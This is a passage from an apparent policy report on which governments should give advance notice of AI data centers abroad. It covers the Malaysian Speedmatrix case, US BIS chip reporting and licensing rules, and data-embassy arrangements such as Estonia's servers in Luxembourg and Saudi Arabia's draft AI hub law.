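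The other allegation, described in the New York Times report about Alibaba, is that a Chinese company used chips that stayed in Malaysia. This would not have required an export permit, because nothing crossed the border. It may also have been ordinary, since industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. On 12 November Johari said that if Speedmatrix had bought the GPUs for its own use in data centers, he could not see which law would allow an investigation.

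Malaysia's position then shifted. Johari had said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from a foreign authority. On 13 November MITI denied that it had ever cleared either company and announced the customs checks. Its staff had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but it described the visits as routine monitoring. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there had been no indication that Megaspeed was moving chips out of Malaysia and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), though Johari said that it had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted to see shipping manifests.

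Singapore's authorities complained on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts during a 2025 investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed. The United States may have had good reasons to withhold information about an open case. Still, three governments on reasonably good terms had each seen part of the chain, and two of them said publicly that the others had given them little help.

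### Malaysia's response to Washington

In mid-November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, to close a route that Chinese companies had used (CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026)). Johari said data centers in Malaysia should comply. The government asked US officials to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data center services for third parties, and it promised to pass the answers on to all 117 approved projects.

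Compliance with US rules is still a sensitive issue for Malaysia. MITI said in its 13 November statement that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account. After the Entity List decision, the ministry told MIDA to contact every data center operator and advise against hosting, leasing space to or serving the seven listed companies. This was advice, so an operator that ignored it would not necessarily break Malaysian law. DayOne needed little persuasion and began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix.

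Commercial pressure was probably at least as strong as the government's advice. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers. One banker said no lender would finance a company once the United States opened an investigation into it. Lenders could be a useful source of information about tenants because they have money at stake and can demand to see the contracts. A notification law could require developers to give the government the same list of major customers they give their banks.

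MIDA sent its circular warning about seven companies to every operator in the country. To support advance notice, it could presumably send them all a form asking who their tenants are, but no law yet obliges them to fill it in.

The two governments disagreed about one of only seven companies. Mustaffa reports that the United States placed three of the seven under Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International. MITI counted two, because PT Megaspeed is an Indonesian subsidiary and does not appear in MIDA's records as an operator or tenant. This possible mistake was easy to find because the list was public. If there were 117 projects and the notices were confidential, similar errors could last for years.

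### Which government knew which part

The table sets out the reported chain at the YTL site. It lists Alibaba as the tenant, but MITI uses that word for Speedmatrix, which leases space in the building. If states agreed to name "the tenant" without defining the word, Malaysia might name Speedmatrix and another state might name Alibaba.

| Role | Company | Home state | Who was best placed to know |
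|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | YTL | Malaysia | Malaysia, from its approvals |
| Chip operator | Speedmatrix | Malaysia, with a parent in Singapore | Malaysia for the subsidiary, Singapore for the parent |
| Reported tenant | Alibaba | China | China, if it asked the company |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | United States | The United States, if it asked Nvidia |

Malaysia knew about the building and that Speedmatrix was in it. Its company registry also showed that Speedmatrix's parent was in Singapore. It's less clear whether any official knew about Alibaba. An inspector visiting the site could have seen the servers but not the customer using them remotely. That customer's name would be in a contract, and no Malaysian rule required anyone to disclose it.

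Nvidia may have known more than the host government. It requires its cloud partners, which include YTL, to give it some information about their customers, and it caps their Chinese business at 49 percent of the services they offer, according to Teoh. This doesn't prove that Nvidia knew about Alibaba, or that it would have told US officials. Shareholders in YTL seem to have known very little. YTL's power company, which holds the data center business, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of 10 November while investors tried to work out how much of its capacity Megaspeed was using.

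If Malaysia had notified other states before the YTL data center opened, giving its address, owner and planned power demand, an accurate notice would have described a Malaysian company's building in Malaysia. Adding the operator would have named Speedmatrix, another Malaysian company. Other governments would have seen the connection to Singapore only if the notice also had to name the operator's parent, and the connection to China only if it had to name whoever was renting the computing power.

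A home-state notice would not necessarily have been better. If the owner's nationality determined the home state, Malaysia would have been both host and home, so the notice would have been the same. If the operator's parent determined it, Singapore would have had to report, but it might not have known who Megaspeed's customers were. China could have required Alibaba to report what it rented abroad, but only if China had joined the agreement and the duty extended to tenants.

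Tenants also change faster than buildings. DayOne moved to end its contract within days of the US listing, and it will presumably find another customer for the 18 megawatts. That is less than a tenth of the average approved project, which is about 200 megawatts (23,500 megawatts across 117 projects). An agreement that required updates only for large changes to a whole site would probably miss a tenancy of this size. Requiring an update for every new customer would produce too many updates to handle, so drafters would need to set a threshold for the computing power one tenant rents, preferably totaled across all its sites.

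Other cases in Malaysia are much easier to detect. In September 2026, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian developer, for dedicated computing capacity at two Malaysian sites (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). Malaysia, Australia and the United States could all have learned of the agreement from the news, so double notification is more likely than a missed one. Malaysia could list the two sites by address, Australia could list them under Firmus, and the United States could list the same computing capacity under OpenAI.

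## United States: reporting rules that follow companies and chips abroad

Under most home-state rules, the US government would have to report a large share of the AI data centers that companies build outside their home countries. Its ability to do so would depend on what it requires companies to tell it. Since 2024 it has tried three instruments: a reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed and dropped, a licensing scheme that BIS adopted but never enforced, and a licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. All three were designed to inform BIS rather than other governments, so at best they would supply the facts for a notice that the US government would still have to send.

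| Instrument | Who files | What the filing covers | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Companies organized under US law | Large computing clusters and training runs | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Never adopted |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Companies with a special authorization | How much of their computing power is abroad | On fixed reporting dates | Never enforced, now rescinded |
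| 2026 rule: five countries | Whoever ships or passes on the chips | Chips for US-headquartered companies, which need no license | Not given in the rule's summary | In force |
| 2026 rule: data centers with certain customers | The shipper, or later the owner or operator | An application for a license | Before shipment or a change of use | In force |

### The 2024 proposal

BIS's September 2024 proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, came closest to requiring advance notice. It carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense.

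Two activities would have triggered a report. One was training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines had network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster threshold was roughly 100,000 H100s. It would be about 50,000 if BIS counted 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast.

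The reporting duty applied to any "covered US person", which meant US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. The cluster threshold did not depend on where the machines were, so an American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi would apparently have counted.

But this test depended on where a company was incorporated, not where it had its headquarters, which left a gap for foreign subsidiaries. A foreign branch is part of the company, whereas a foreign subsidiary is a separate company, usually organized under the host state's law. An American group that held its cluster through a Malaysian subsidiary could have argued that the subsidiary was not a covered person and that the parent did not possess the cluster. In one respect the test was broader than a headquarters test, because it would have covered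 the Delaware subsidiary of a Japanese group.

The reporting rule would have only partly covered tenants. A company that rented its chips might not "possess" a cluster, but it would still have had to report a very large training run. That report would have described a model, so BIS would have had to ask which building the company was using. A tenant that only answered users' queries might have had nothing to report.

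Companies had to report activities under way and any they planned to begin within six months. How much warning this gave BIS depends on when a company starts "developing" a cluster. If development begins with construction, BIS could have heard of a project well over a year before it opened. If it begins when the chips arrive, BIS would have had six months' notice at most. In either case, the notice could have been up to three months shorter because reports were quarterly, and a plan made just after one report could wait for the next.

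The information would have been fairly useful to other governments. The executive order called for reports on the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. BIS could have asked follow-up questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. But the answers were to be confidential, and the proposal had no procedure for sharing them with the host state, let alone with third countries.

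President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the proposal. As a result, nobody knows how companies would have interpreted "possession" or how many clusters abroad they would have reported.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A few days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued a much larger rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the controls on advanced chips, added a control on the weights (the learned parameters) of some AI models, and created new exceptions for trusted buyers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, the rule divided countries into three tiers. The first was exempt from licensing, and BIS would presume approval for the second and denial for the third, which included China.

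The part closest to a home-state duty was an authorization for whole companies. A company that became a "universal validated end user" could have built data centers in many countries without a license for each shipment. Only companies based in the United States or certain close allies could apply. In return they had to accept limits on where they put their computing power, which a copy of the conditions on CustomsMobile sets out:

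- no more than 25 percent of the company's total outside the United States and the listed allies
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group
- for US-headquartered companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put up to 500,000 of them abroad. At most 250,000 could have been outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any one country outside that group, such as Malaysia.

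These percentages covered chips owned by the company and all its parents and subsidiaries, so the group could not have escaped the limits by holding chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. This closed the gap in the 2024 proposal. The company would have had to know its worldwide stock of AI chips and the share in each country, and it would have measured the 50 percent limit on fixed reporting dates.

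Even so, a government could have checked all three limits with one total per country. A company with 60,000 H100s in Malaysia would have met the 7 percent limit whether the chips were in one building or ten. Other states could have used such totals to check a host's declaration, but not to find a facility the host had left out.

Another provision would have given BIS earlier information about individual projects. For certain transactions, according to a Hogan Lovells note on JD Supra, the final recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the allied group or give anyone outside it access through the cloud. BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment if the chips had a combined TPP above 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s (253,000,000 ÷ 15,800). BIS would have learned of a big allied project before any of its chips shipped, though probably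 not before construction began.

The rule also updated a 2024 authorization that BIS granted to individual data centers. An approved data center might have had to admit US officials for on-site inspections, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), and could move chips within a country only to another of its approved locations. A list of approved sites is much more useful for notice than a list of approved companies. Approving individual sites is also more intrusive, because US inspections would need the host state's consent as well as the company's.

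Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, when it confirmed that the rule had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS removed most of the rule but not all of it. One surviving part is the worldwide scope of the provision that applies US controls to certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

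### The test of headquarters since 2023

BIS has used a headquarters test since November 2023, when it introduced the license requirement for companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or owned by a company based there. The Diffusion Rule later moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it was unclear whether that part still applied.

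BIS said in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. An exporter sending chips to Johor must therefore find out who ultimately owns the buyer.

BIS thus makes exporters trace ownership across borders, but mainly to identify Chinese companies. A home-state duty to give notice would require the same tracing for American companies. That should be easier, since the United States can question the parent company directly and the parent has little reason to hide its subsidiaries.

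The 2023 requirement covered chips that a Chinese company received, but not chips that it rented. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If Alibaba used chips in Johor that belonged to someone else, US export rules generally did not require an application to BIS for that use.

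### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was meant to close that gap. The Commerce Department issued the rule without first asking for comments, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Both Bureau documents call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that changed the official term.

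The rule has two license requirements that matter for notice, one based on where the chips go and the other on who uses them.

The first covers advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It does not apply if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. But this exclusion is conditional on reports, which Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must make. A reexporter ships the chips from one foreign country to another, and a transferor passes them on within a country.

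The reports therefore come from whoever moves the chips, which may not be the company that will run them. If Nvidia sold chips to a server manufacturer in Taiwan, which shipped finished machines to Microsoft in Johor, the manufacturer might file the report. A data center that bought from three suppliers could appear in three sets of reports. BIS would have to combine them to count the chips in the building, and it could count some chips twice if they changed hands on the way.

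The rule's summary mentions "certain reporting requirements" without giving their content or deadlines. Their usefulness as notice depends on whether a report must identify the building and whether it is due before the chips leave. A report filed before shipment with the address, the quantity and the end user would contain most of what another government needs. If BIS received only the customer's name and a quantity months after shipment, it would still have to ask where the chips were.

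The phrase "recipient or end user" is also open to dispute. Firmus, an Australian developer, is to supply OpenAI in Malaysia. Chips sent to Firmus would need a license unless BIS counted OpenAI, the tenant, as the end user. In that case, the chip supplier would file a report instead.

This part of the rule gives BIS less advance information about American companies than about others. BIS must approve an application before the chips are shipped, but US-headquartered companies don't have to apply. BIS made a similar choice in July, when it let approved companies send chips to the UAE without licenses. Both decisions make sense if the purpose is to keep chips away from China. They are unhelpful for a home-state duty to give notice, because BIS asks for the least advance information about the projects that the United States would have to report.

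The list of countries also leaves out many hosts. An American data center in Britain, for instance, would apparently need neither a license nor a report under this part of the rule. A government that wanted to give notice of all its companies' projects abroad would need reports on projects in every host country, including the ones it trusts.

The second license requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A company needs a license to supply advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot escape the requirement by not asking. BIS will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers,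 are exempt, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) notes that this exemption too depends on reporting.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later begins to provide that much computing power to a Chinese company, the data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a license. A Malaysian owner might then have to tell the US government about a Chinese customer in Malaysia, although Malaysian law does not require it to tell the Malaysian government. Data centers must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so they will collect the facts that the Malaysian notice of the YTL site would have lacked.

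Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license or face future restrictions. By calendar count, that period ends on 17 February 2027. The applications could give BIS a rough inventory of these data centers. If a large share of the Malaysian operators that serve the Chinese market apply, BIS will soon know more about Chinese tenants in Johor than the Malaysian government does.

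That depends on compliance, which is far from certain. Operators can stop serving Chinese customers, claim the recommender exemption or dispute the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of what BIS says about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", and a company that agrees may not want to volunteer a list.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A volume of computing power is "significant" under the rule if it exceeds 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

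The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also applies the measure to single chips. Its January rule on exports to China and Macau made a TPP below 21,000 one of the conditions for case-by-case review. An agreement on notice could likewise use one unit for a chip, a tenancy or a whole campus, and the parties would not need to revise the threshold each time chips became faster.

The threshold of 760 H100s is very low by the standards of current projects. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that many H100s would need about 1 megawatt, or half a percent of the average approved project in Malaysia. The 18 megawatts that Speedmatrix leased from DayOne would be enough for nearly 13,000 H100s, about 17 times the threshold. The 2024 proposal's cluster threshold was about 130 times higher than the new one.

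In 2024 BIS proposed a threshold based on the computing power of a cluster, whoever used it. The threshold in the new rule counts only the computing power that a data center provides to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and crossing it triggers a license requirement, not a notice of construction. The Abu Dhabi campus could grow to 5 gigawatts without a filing under this part of the rule if it had no such customers. An old data center in Johor could need a license because it rented a few racks to them.

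The threshold also applies separately to each site unless the sites are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites would apparently stay below the threshold everywhere while using 7,000 chips in total. Training a large model across those sites would be difficult, but the company could easily use them to answer users' queries. Not counting the total would be a serious omission in an agreement meant to track how much computing power a company uses abroad. It matters less to BIS, which is more concerned with single concentrations of chips large enough to train or run advanced models.

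### How many hosts a home state can cover

The main advantage of a headquarters test is its reach. One government can question a parent company about its data centers in thirty countries, whether or not each host has a disclosure law. Malaysia, for example, is still considering one. By Richardson and colleagues' count, a single US reporting law could cover more than half of AI investment outside the United States, coverage that would otherwise require separate laws in many host countries.

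A headquarters test also works for companies that operate through subsidiaries, as long as it is applied to the ultimate parent. The Diffusion Rule's company-wide count shows how a law could do this. The United States could write a workable home-state reporting law from language BIS has already drafted by combining that count with the 2024 proposal's six-month look-ahead and its treatment of location. Most of the remaining work would be defining terms, especially "possession" for companies that rent.

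But a US headquarters test would not cover G42, YTL or Firmus, because they are based elsewhere. The 2026 rule covers such companies through their chips, so the United States acts more as a supplier state than a home state. The rule has very broad reach now because American chip designs dominate, but that reach will shrink if hosts buy more chips from other countries. The operator of a Malaysian data center that used only Huawei chips would presumably have nothing to file under the rule, and other governments relying on US information might not learn of the data center.

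China would need its own reporting rules for Chinese companies. Alibaba has good commercial reasons not to disclose what it rents abroad, because its landlord might lose access to American chips as a result. An agreement might get fuller reports if it barred governments from using them to enforce export controls, but the United States seems unlikely to accept that.

A data center's home state can also change through a sale, even if the chips stay in place. Suppose an American company receives chips in Johor under the exclusion and later sells its Malaysian subsidiary to a Singaporean group. Under a home-only rule, the United States would drop the facility from its list, and Singapore would have to add it. If Singapore had not joined the agreement or did not notice the sale, the facility would disappear from the notices. The parties could prevent this by requiring the old home state to report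 the sale and name the buyer.

A company can also meet the test in two countries at once, as G42 might after a sale to American investors. This would matter little for licensing if a Chinese group's subsidiary had its headquarters in California, because the separate requirement for Chinese-owned companies would still apply. But if the test were used for notice, both countries could report the same data center.

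### Objections from hosts, and who sees the information

Host governments may resent these rules even when they do not object to the reporting itself, because information they help collect about their data centers might be used as evidence against them. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the 2026 rule. It lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

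The two Southeast Asian hosts most affected have so far been cautious. Two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement on 17 November that they were studying the rule, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). EconoTimes adds that they were discussing its scope with US officials and exploring ways to preserve trusted access to advanced chips. Malaysia told its data centers to comply. Neither government rejected the American demand for information outright, perhaps because both want the chips.

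Hosts would have a stronger objection if the United States collected this information without sharing it with them, as may happen under current law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, generally bars the Commerce Department from releasing licensing information to the public unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. Companies have legitimate reasons to want this protection, since an application can reveal a customer, a price or the size of a future product. The law would not necessarily prevent a confidential notice to another government, but American officials would need clear authority to send one, which a treaty could provide.

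On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia wanted the United States to share the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips.

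The United States may not have such a list ready. Before 19 November, most advanced chips bound for Malaysia seem not to have needed a license, so BIS would have few applications covering the chips already there. It would have to reconstruct the names from export filings or ask Nvidia and the server manufacturers. Some names would belong to distributors or companies that had since resold the chips, and Malaysia would still have to find out which building each shipment had gone to.

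## Data embassies: when the host accepts another state's law

American export rules apply to chips in Malaysia and the UAE, but both hosts still apply their own law to the buildings. Some hosts have agreed to give up part of that authority. A *data embassy* is a data center in one state where another state's law applies, wholly or partly, under a treaty or a law of the host. The other state, called the *guest state*, isn't always a company's home state, because the guest government sometimes runs the servers itself. If an agreement required notice of data centers, the host and the guest might each argue that the other should report a data embassy.

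### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia wanted a copy of its essential government data and services abroad in case an attack destroyed the servers at home. In June 2017 it signed a hosting agreement with Luxembourg. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement to Luxembourg's parliament, contains the text and the Luxembourg government's explanatory notes. Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data center owned by the Luxembourg government, according to the OECD. Euronews (2019) describes the data embassy as little more than a room full of servers.

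Luxembourg gave up most of its power to inspect Estonia's data embassy. Article 3 of their agreement makes the premises *inviolable*, so no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, and nobody may search or seize them. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another dangerous emergency that needs immediate action. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and Luxembourg may not search Estonia's data, which have the status of state archives.

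But the room is still in Luxembourg, and Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect it from intrusion and damage "within the territory of Luxembourg", so Luxembourg remains responsible for policing outside the room. Estonian staff get no personal immunity. Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. The agreement has no clause on electricity and requires only that the premises be in full working condition. Luxembourg presumably controls the supply because it owns the building.

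The agreement also has no provision applying Estonian law in the room. It limits what Luxembourg can do there. Under Article 8, the agreement is governed by international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg law. Siim Sikkut, Estonia's chief information officer, went further when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Another Estonian official, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017), claimed jurisdiction only over the data, which fits the agreement better.

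Luxembourg says in its notes that the center is not legally an embassy and that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't apply. Mando Rachovitsa, a law scholar at Nottingham, reads the agreement as giving the center diplomatic status but also places it in Luxembourg's territory, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). The disagreement matters little for notice, because even a real embassy remains subject to the host's laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* explains.

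Luxembourg could still report the facility. It knows the address and floor space, and can presumably read the electricity meter. It may also have a list of the equipment, because the agreement leaves what Estonia installs to be agreed between the two states' authorities. But it could not go in to check the list or see what the servers were doing, since any usage logs stored there would be Estonian archives. This matters little for a government backup, but at an AI data center the same immunity would keep the host from learning who was using the chips or whether they were training a large model.

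### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has proposed a much broader scheme that would open data embassies to private companies as well as governments. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), put a draft Global AI Hub Law out for comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". A hub could be a whole data center or a clearly demarcated part of one.

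The table combines CMS's account with Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest government | A company | A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose law applies | The guest state's | The guest state's | For customer content, the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
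| What it needs | An agreement between the two states | An agreement between the states and another with the company | Saudi approval of the provider |
| What Saudi authorities can still do | Enter in an emergency | The same, unless the parties agree otherwise | Act against content that could harm Saudi Arabia or another state |

In a virtual hub, the courts of the customer's state would have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce those courts' orders. For the other two kinds of hub, the agreement between the states would set the immunities, which would presumably determine which cases about the hub Saudi courts could hear.

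Saudi Arabia would keep considerable power over all three. A "competent authority", which the Council of Ministers has yet to name, would oversee compliance and coordinate the agreements. The Council could end any arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations with the guest state ceased. Saudi Arabia would also protect private hubs and supply the resources they need, presumably including electricity.

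The law doesn't appear to be in force. CMS's undated guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says the government has not enacted it, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still called it a draft on 27 August 2026.

Hubs could become very large. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Nvidia would ship 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand chips and 500 megawatts. A hub using even a tenth of that power would be far bigger than Estonia's room. Analysts told the magazine that embassy status would help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. That seems doubtful under current US rules, which depend on where chips go and who uses them, not on whose law applies in the building.

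### Arrangements by treaty and by statute

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework for data embassies and distinguishes two legal bases: a treaty between host and guest, as in Luxembourg, and a statute in which the host lets foreign law apply to certain facilities. Bahrain passed such a statute in 2018 and approves cases one by one. Data in its cloud centers can remain under Swiss law, for example. The Forum considers treaties better at keeping the host out and statutes quicker to put in place. Saudi Arabia's draft statute combines the two, since private and extended hubs would also need an agreement between governments.

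The main difference for notice is whether the guest state has agreed to anything. Estonia negotiated its agreement with Luxembourg, so it knows about the facility and could have accepted a duty to report it. Under a statute like Bahrain's, a company might choose its home country's law without that country's government promising anything, or perhaps even hearing about it, so it would be unreasonable to expect that government to report the facility. A host can also normally amend its own statute alone, whereas Luxembourg needs Estonia's consent to change their agreement.

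The Forum wants hosting arrangements to settle immunities, disputes, access, data disclosure, privacy and commercial use. It doesn't mention which state should tell others that the facility exists, and neither do Baker Botts lawyers in their list of treaty terms for Bloomberg Law. The omission is understandable because nobody yet has to give such notice. The Forum also proposes a joint commission to regularly review audits and technical data from the facility, and this commission could supply the facts for a notice.

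### Three ways to word the duty

Suppose Saudi Arabia enacts the draft and agrees with Japan to set up an extended hub, a 20-megawatt hall in a 100-megawatt data center near Riyadh. Japanese law applies in the hall, and a Japanese company runs the chips. Both states have joined an agreement that requires advance notice of AI data centers. Which state must give notice of the hall depends on how the agreement describes the facilities each must report.

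| Wording | Estonia's room in Luxembourg | The Japanese hall near Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| "On its territory" | Luxembourg | Saudi Arabia |
| "Under its jurisdiction" | Probably both | Probably both, though each could point to the other |
| "Under its control" | Estonia for the servers, Luxembourg for the building | Japan, Saudi Arabia, both or neither |

Under the wording **"on its territory,"** Saudi Arabia would have to report all 100 megawatts, because the hall is in Saudi Arabia whatever law applies inside. A recent arbitration supports this reading. Spentech, a Kenyan company, was hired to do construction work on the UAE's embassy in Mogadishu, Somalia. After a payment dispute, it brought a claim under the Kenya-UAE investment treaty, which covered investments "in the territory of" the UAE. Spentech argued that the embassy qualified because the UAE had legal privileges there. The tribunal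 disagreed and read "territory" as a place, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Is an Embassy “Territory”?* (2026).

Beichen Ding, who wrote the analysis, warns that "territory" can mean different things in different areas of law, and this was one tribunal's reading of one investment treaty. But the geographic reading seems even more natural for a duty to report a building. Drafters could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating that the duty covers facilities where another state's law applies.

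In the phrase "under its jurisdiction," jurisdiction can mean the power to make rules, hear cases, or enforce rules and judgments. Japan would make the rules for the hall. It could also enforce them there if Saudi Arabia consented. *Data Extraterritoriality*, in the Texas Law Review, quotes this rule on consent from the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of international law and cyber operations. Saudi Arabia could still enter in an emergency or cancel the arrangement. Both states would have some jurisdiction, so both might have to report.

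The two states could then easily report the same capacity twice. If Saudi Arabia reported the whole data center and Japan reported the hall, other states might count 120 megawatts. The hall's 20 megawatts could also go unreported if Saudi Arabia decided that the hall was under Japanese jurisdiction and reported only 80 megawatts, while Japan assumed that the Saudi notice covered everything.

The phrase **"under its control"** depends more on facts than on law, but it doesn't specify which facts. Saudi Arabia can cut the electricity. The Japanese company decides what the chips do. Japan can give the company legal orders but has no staff at the data center. If control means running the machines, neither state has it, and neither would have to report. If it means being able to shut the data center down, Saudi Arabia has it, and if it means legal power over the operator, Japan does. According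 to Internet Policy Review, Saudi Arabia's plans also depend on American chips, software and cloud platforms, so one could argue that the United States has some control too.

The answer is simpler in a private hub, where the guest government runs the machines and so controls them in the most ordinary sense. But a home-only rule would have a different problem there, because it defines the home state by a company's headquarters and the operator isn't a company. Drafters would have to state that a government operating a data center abroad counts as the data center's home state.

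Virtual hubs raise few of these difficulties if drafters distinguish the data from the building. One provider might have customers from a dozen countries, with each customer's content under a different law, but the building and the provider's chips would stay under Saudi law. Advance notice describes a facility and its chips, so Saudi Arabia would be the obvious state to give it. If a treaty instead referred to "computing under a state's jurisdiction", twelve other governments might each have grounds to report the same servers, and the list of governments would change whenever a customer left.

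### Naming the reporting state in the hosting agreement

The host and guest could avoid most of these disputes by specifying in the hosting agreement which of them gives notice. For the hall near Riyadh, a clause might require Saudi Arabia to give notice of the whole data center and identify the hall as a Japanese hub. Japan would supply the number and type of chips and the operator's name before the chips arrived, and would send corrections later. The clause should also state that passing on these facts doesn't breach the hub's immunities.

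The host is usually the better state to give notice, because it learns of the construction early and can report the hub and the rest of the site in one notice. The guest is the better choice if the host has not joined the agreement on notice.

The Saudi draft already has something close to such a clause. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the guest state in a private hub is responsible for compliance with all relevant international legal requirements, which might include a future duty to give notice. But it's unclear whether this covers only the guest's own obligations or Saudi Arabia's as well, and a clause about reporting would have to be more specific.

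A hosting agreement also couldn't release the host from its promises to other states. If the notice agreement required Saudi Arabia to report every facility on its territory, a hosting agreement with Japan would not change that. The notice agreement itself would have to let the two states choose which of them reports, and require them to tell the other parties. It could also leave the host responsible if the guest failed to report. Companies have another reason to want the guest named. The Baker Botts lawyers warn that a company may unknowingly break US sanctions if it can't tell which state is behind a data embassy.

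For a virtual hub, which may have no agreement between governments, Saudi Arabia could put the reporting terms in its approval of the provider. Any such terms should last until the machines are removed or the host takes over the reporting, since machines can remain after the hub's legal status ends. The Saudi draft gives customers of a virtual hub 120 days to move their data. Estonia and Luxembourg could add a reporting clause to their agreement by mutual written consent, although a room of backup servers is probably too small to need one.

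## What draft AI agreements say about facilities abroad

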